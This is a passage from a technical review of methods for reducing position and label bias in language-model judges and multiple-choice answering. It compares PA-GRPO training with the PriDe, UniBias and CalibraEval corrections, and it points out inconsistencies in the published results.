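GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, and training makes the replies that earn an above-average reward more likely. If a judge always answers A in both orders, its replies are all right in one order and all wrong in the other. Every reply to a given prompt then earns the same reward, so ordinary GRPO provides no training signal. PA-GRPO pools the replies from all orders of a question, eight per order, and scores each reply by $(r - \mu)/\sigma$, where $r$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over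 the whole pool. The right replies then score above average and the wrong ones below. The reward is +1 or −1 for correctness plus +1 or −1 for agreement across orders, with small adjustments for length and format. A judging pair has two orders, and a multiple-choice question has five, the four rotations and a reversal.

The training data were human votes from Chatbot Arena and questions from MMLU's training set. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues kept only the examples on which Llama changed its answer when the order changed.

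The next table gives average consistent accuracy in percent. "GRPO" is ordinary GRPO with the same budget, treating each order as a separate prompt.

| Model and task | Unadjusted | PriDe | UniBias | CalibraEval | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, judging | 19.2 | 38.5 | 43.1 | 27.8 | 57.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 8B, multiple choice | 54.4 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 52.3 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, judging | 49.9 | 55.1 | 37.8 | 55.5 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
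| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 64.9 | 69.7 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 71.9 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, judging | 64.1 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 64.9 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, multiple choice | 74.5 | 79.4 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 82.5 |

Ordinary GRPO produced most of the improvement over the unadjusted models. Pooling the orders and rewarding agreement added 1 to 6 points. With Llama on MT-Bench, the agreement reward alone raised GRPO's consistency from 80.6% to 83.1%, pooling alone raised it to 84.2%, and the two together raised it to 88.0%.

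Training with labels does not guarantee an improvement. PIF, an older supervised method in the same comparison, lowered Llama's accuracy on PreferenceBench from 60.8% to 54.3%.

Besides reducing bias, training also teaches a model to answer better. On ARC-Challenge, the unadjusted Llama scored 78.9% by majority vote over all 24 orders of the options, which should cancel most of its label preference. After training with PA-GRPO, it scored 86.5% in single orders without reasoning first. Lower bias is unlikely to explain a score so far above the majority vote.

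### Reasoning as a competing explanation

A separate test compared Llama with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, before and after training. These are averages over the benchmarks, in percent:

| Llama 8B | Judging accuracy | Judging consistency | Multiple-choice accuracy | Multiple-choice consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted, direct answer | 54.0 | 28.5 | 51.5 | 63.8 |
| Unadjusted, reasoning first | 61.4 | 63.6 | 57.2 | 70.8 |
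| PA-GRPO, direct answer | 71.9 | 75.6 | 61.3 | 74.0 |
| PA-GRPO, reasoning first | 73.0 | 79.1 | 63.1 | 77.3 |

The main results compare the first row with the last, so part of the apparent benefit of training comes from reasoning. Training alone still produced a large gain in judging accuracy, about 18 points for direct answers and 12 with reasoning.

The effect of the corrections depends even more on how the models are tested. All three methods made the models more consistent when they answered directly, but less consistent when they reasoned first. Reasoning first with no correction gave Llama a judging consistency of 63.6%, compared with 46.1% for PriDe, 53.1% for UniBias and 34.2% for CalibraEval.

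The paper does not make clear whether the models reasoned before answering or answered directly. Its default prompt asks the model to reason before giving a letter, and the results in its RStd table all use that prompt. But the same table's values for the unadjusted Llama fit the direct-answer scores. The paper also does not explain where in a written reply the researchers read the label probabilities. This matters because a prior or a threshold has little effect after the model has reasoned.

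### Changing only the labels or only the order

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tested the trained Llama with the letters rotated while the options stayed in place, and with the options moved together with their letters. The table gives consistency in percent.

| Change | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench | GPQA | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 92.2 | 79.0 | 62.8 | 87.5 | 67.2 | 95.6 | 83.8 |
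| Order only | 85.1 | 45.5 | 66.9 | 82.0 | 65.0 | 91.9 | 80.5 |
| Both, as in training | 88.0 | 58.3 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 57.2 | 92.9 | 81.9 |

On every benchmark except PreferenceBench, moving the options affected the model's answers more than changing their letters did. This adds to the evidence that position matters more than the label symbol in newer models, though the test covers only one model, and only after training. The researchers did not run it on the unadjusted models or on any of the corrections.

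On PreferenceBench, consistency was 87.2% when labels and positions changed together, but below 67% when only one of them changed. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 89.3% to about 81% in both tests where only one changed. PA-GRPO had trained the model on lists that always ran from A to D, and some of the model's stability seems to depend on that format.

A reworded prompt made little difference. The trained Llama's RStd stayed within about a point of its original value on all seven benchmarks.

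### How fair was the comparison?

The researchers had an interest in the outcome because the corrections competed with their own training method. Training also used correct answers and far more computation. Each training example required 16 or 40 written replies per round, while the corrections needed only a small sample, mostly without labels. Knowing that training works better does not help an evaluator who cannot retrain a model.

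The fitting is harder to judge, because the researchers do not report the size of any of the sets they used to fit the corrections, or whether the UniBias search used labels. For each dataset, they fitted PriDe on a small subset of the test set, CalibraEval on a small unlabelled set and UniBias on a small support set.

CalibraEval's results on Llama suggest that something went wrong in its fitting. On RewardBench, PriDe reduced the model's RStd from 33.1 points to 2.9, but CalibraEval reduced it only to 29.4. Both methods only move a threshold here, so CalibraEval's fitting could have reached PriDe's threshold, which gave more consistent verdicts (52.8% compared with 34.4%). The cause could be a small or unrepresentative estimation set, or code based on the misprinted gradient in the original paper.

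The baselines did not include permutation averaging, the obvious alternative. For multiple-choice questions, the unadjusted models' consistent accuracy can stand in for it, because that measure comes from a vote over 24 orders of the options. The vote averaged 54.4% for Llama, 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 74.5% for Qwen3-32B, while PriDe's accuracy in single orders averaged 56.6%, 64.8% and 75.0%. PriDe would then match a vote that takes about 20 times as much computation.

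This result is surprisingly good, given that averaging clearly beat PriDe in the original experiments. PriDe also raised the accuracy of the vote on GPQA, from 46.7% to 58.5% for Qwen3-32B. A gain of nearly 12 points over such a vote is hard to attribute to dividing by a prior. The runs with and without PriDe may have differed in some other way, such as whether the model reasoned before answering.

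When a model judges a pair of answers in both orders, a vote over its two verdicts can only end in agreement or a tie. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders can break those ties. The unadjusted Llama was right in both orders on 22.2% of MT-Bench pairs and gave contradictory verdicts on 74.8%. Based on the published scores, averaging would have to choose correctly on 54% of the contradictory pairs to match CalibraEval's accuracy, 58% to match PriDe's and 62% to match UniBias's.

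Some of the published numbers also contradict each other. A judge is right in exactly one order whenever its two verdicts conflict, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{consistent accuracy} + \frac{100 - \text{consistency}}{2}$$

The unadjusted Llama's scores on MT-Bench fit this formula exactly, as $22.2 + 37.4 = 59.6$. Several scores for the Qwen models differ from it by 2 to 7 points. Qwen3-32B has a reported accuracy of 55.4% on JudgeBench, but its other two scores imply 48.7%. Replies without a readable letter can't explain this gap, because they could only make accuracy lower than the formula predicts.

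Such errors can reverse a conclusion. CalibraEval appears to lower Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PreferenceBench from 82.3% to 76.5%, but the accuracy implied by its other scores is 83.7%, a small gain. Differences of a few points between corrections on the Qwen models are therefore not reliable. The large effects are more reliable, including the finding that UniBias makes Qwen3-8B a worse judge, where all three measures are consistent with each other.

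### Other direct comparisons

CalibraEval reduced bias more than PriDe in the CalibraEval experiments, while the 2026 experiments found the reverse on a Llama model of the same version and size. Li and colleagues reduced the model's average RStd from 13.1 points to 12.0 with PriDe and to 6.6 with CalibraEval. On the same three benchmarks, the 2026 experiments reduced it from 36.0 to 5.3 with PriDe and to 24.7 with CalibraEval. The different starting points show how much the bias itself depended on the set-up. Both groups were testing new methods of their own, but only Li and colleagues had a stake in whether PriDe or CalibraEval did better.

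In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tested PriDe, CalibraEval and majority voting over ten random answer orders. Their own method moves the correct answer away from the positions a model tends to choose, so it needs the answer key and is useful only for building tests. They asked each question five times with the same prompt and counted how often the model was right. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on 500 CommonsenseQA questions.

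| Method | Right all five times | Right at least three times | Wrong all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 337 | 419 | 34 |
| PriDe | 368 | 435 | 32 |
| CalibraEval | 401 | 426 | 57 |
| Majority vote | 389 | 435 | 33 |

PriDe tied with voting on the number of questions that the model usually got right, and CalibraEval was behind by nine questions out of 500. The 2026 comparison also placed PriDe a little ahead on multiple-choice accuracy, but the margin here is small. CalibraEval made the model's answers more repeatable, including its wrong ones.

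The test also measures how random the replies to one prompt are, not whether they change when the options are reordered. In describing the baselines, Jeong and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the label probabilities that both corrections need. Their text and tables also disagree on some counts.

Most other recent studies include only one of the three methods. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* tests CalibraEval, while Guda and colleagues and *RBCorr* test PriDe. In *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, He, Zheng and Han (2026) call the lack of standard test protocols for comparing results across tasks a central bottleneck. He and Zheng also worked on PA-GRPO, so the survey is not an independent check on that comparison. However, the conflicting results for PriDe and CalibraEval support the survey's point about test protocols.
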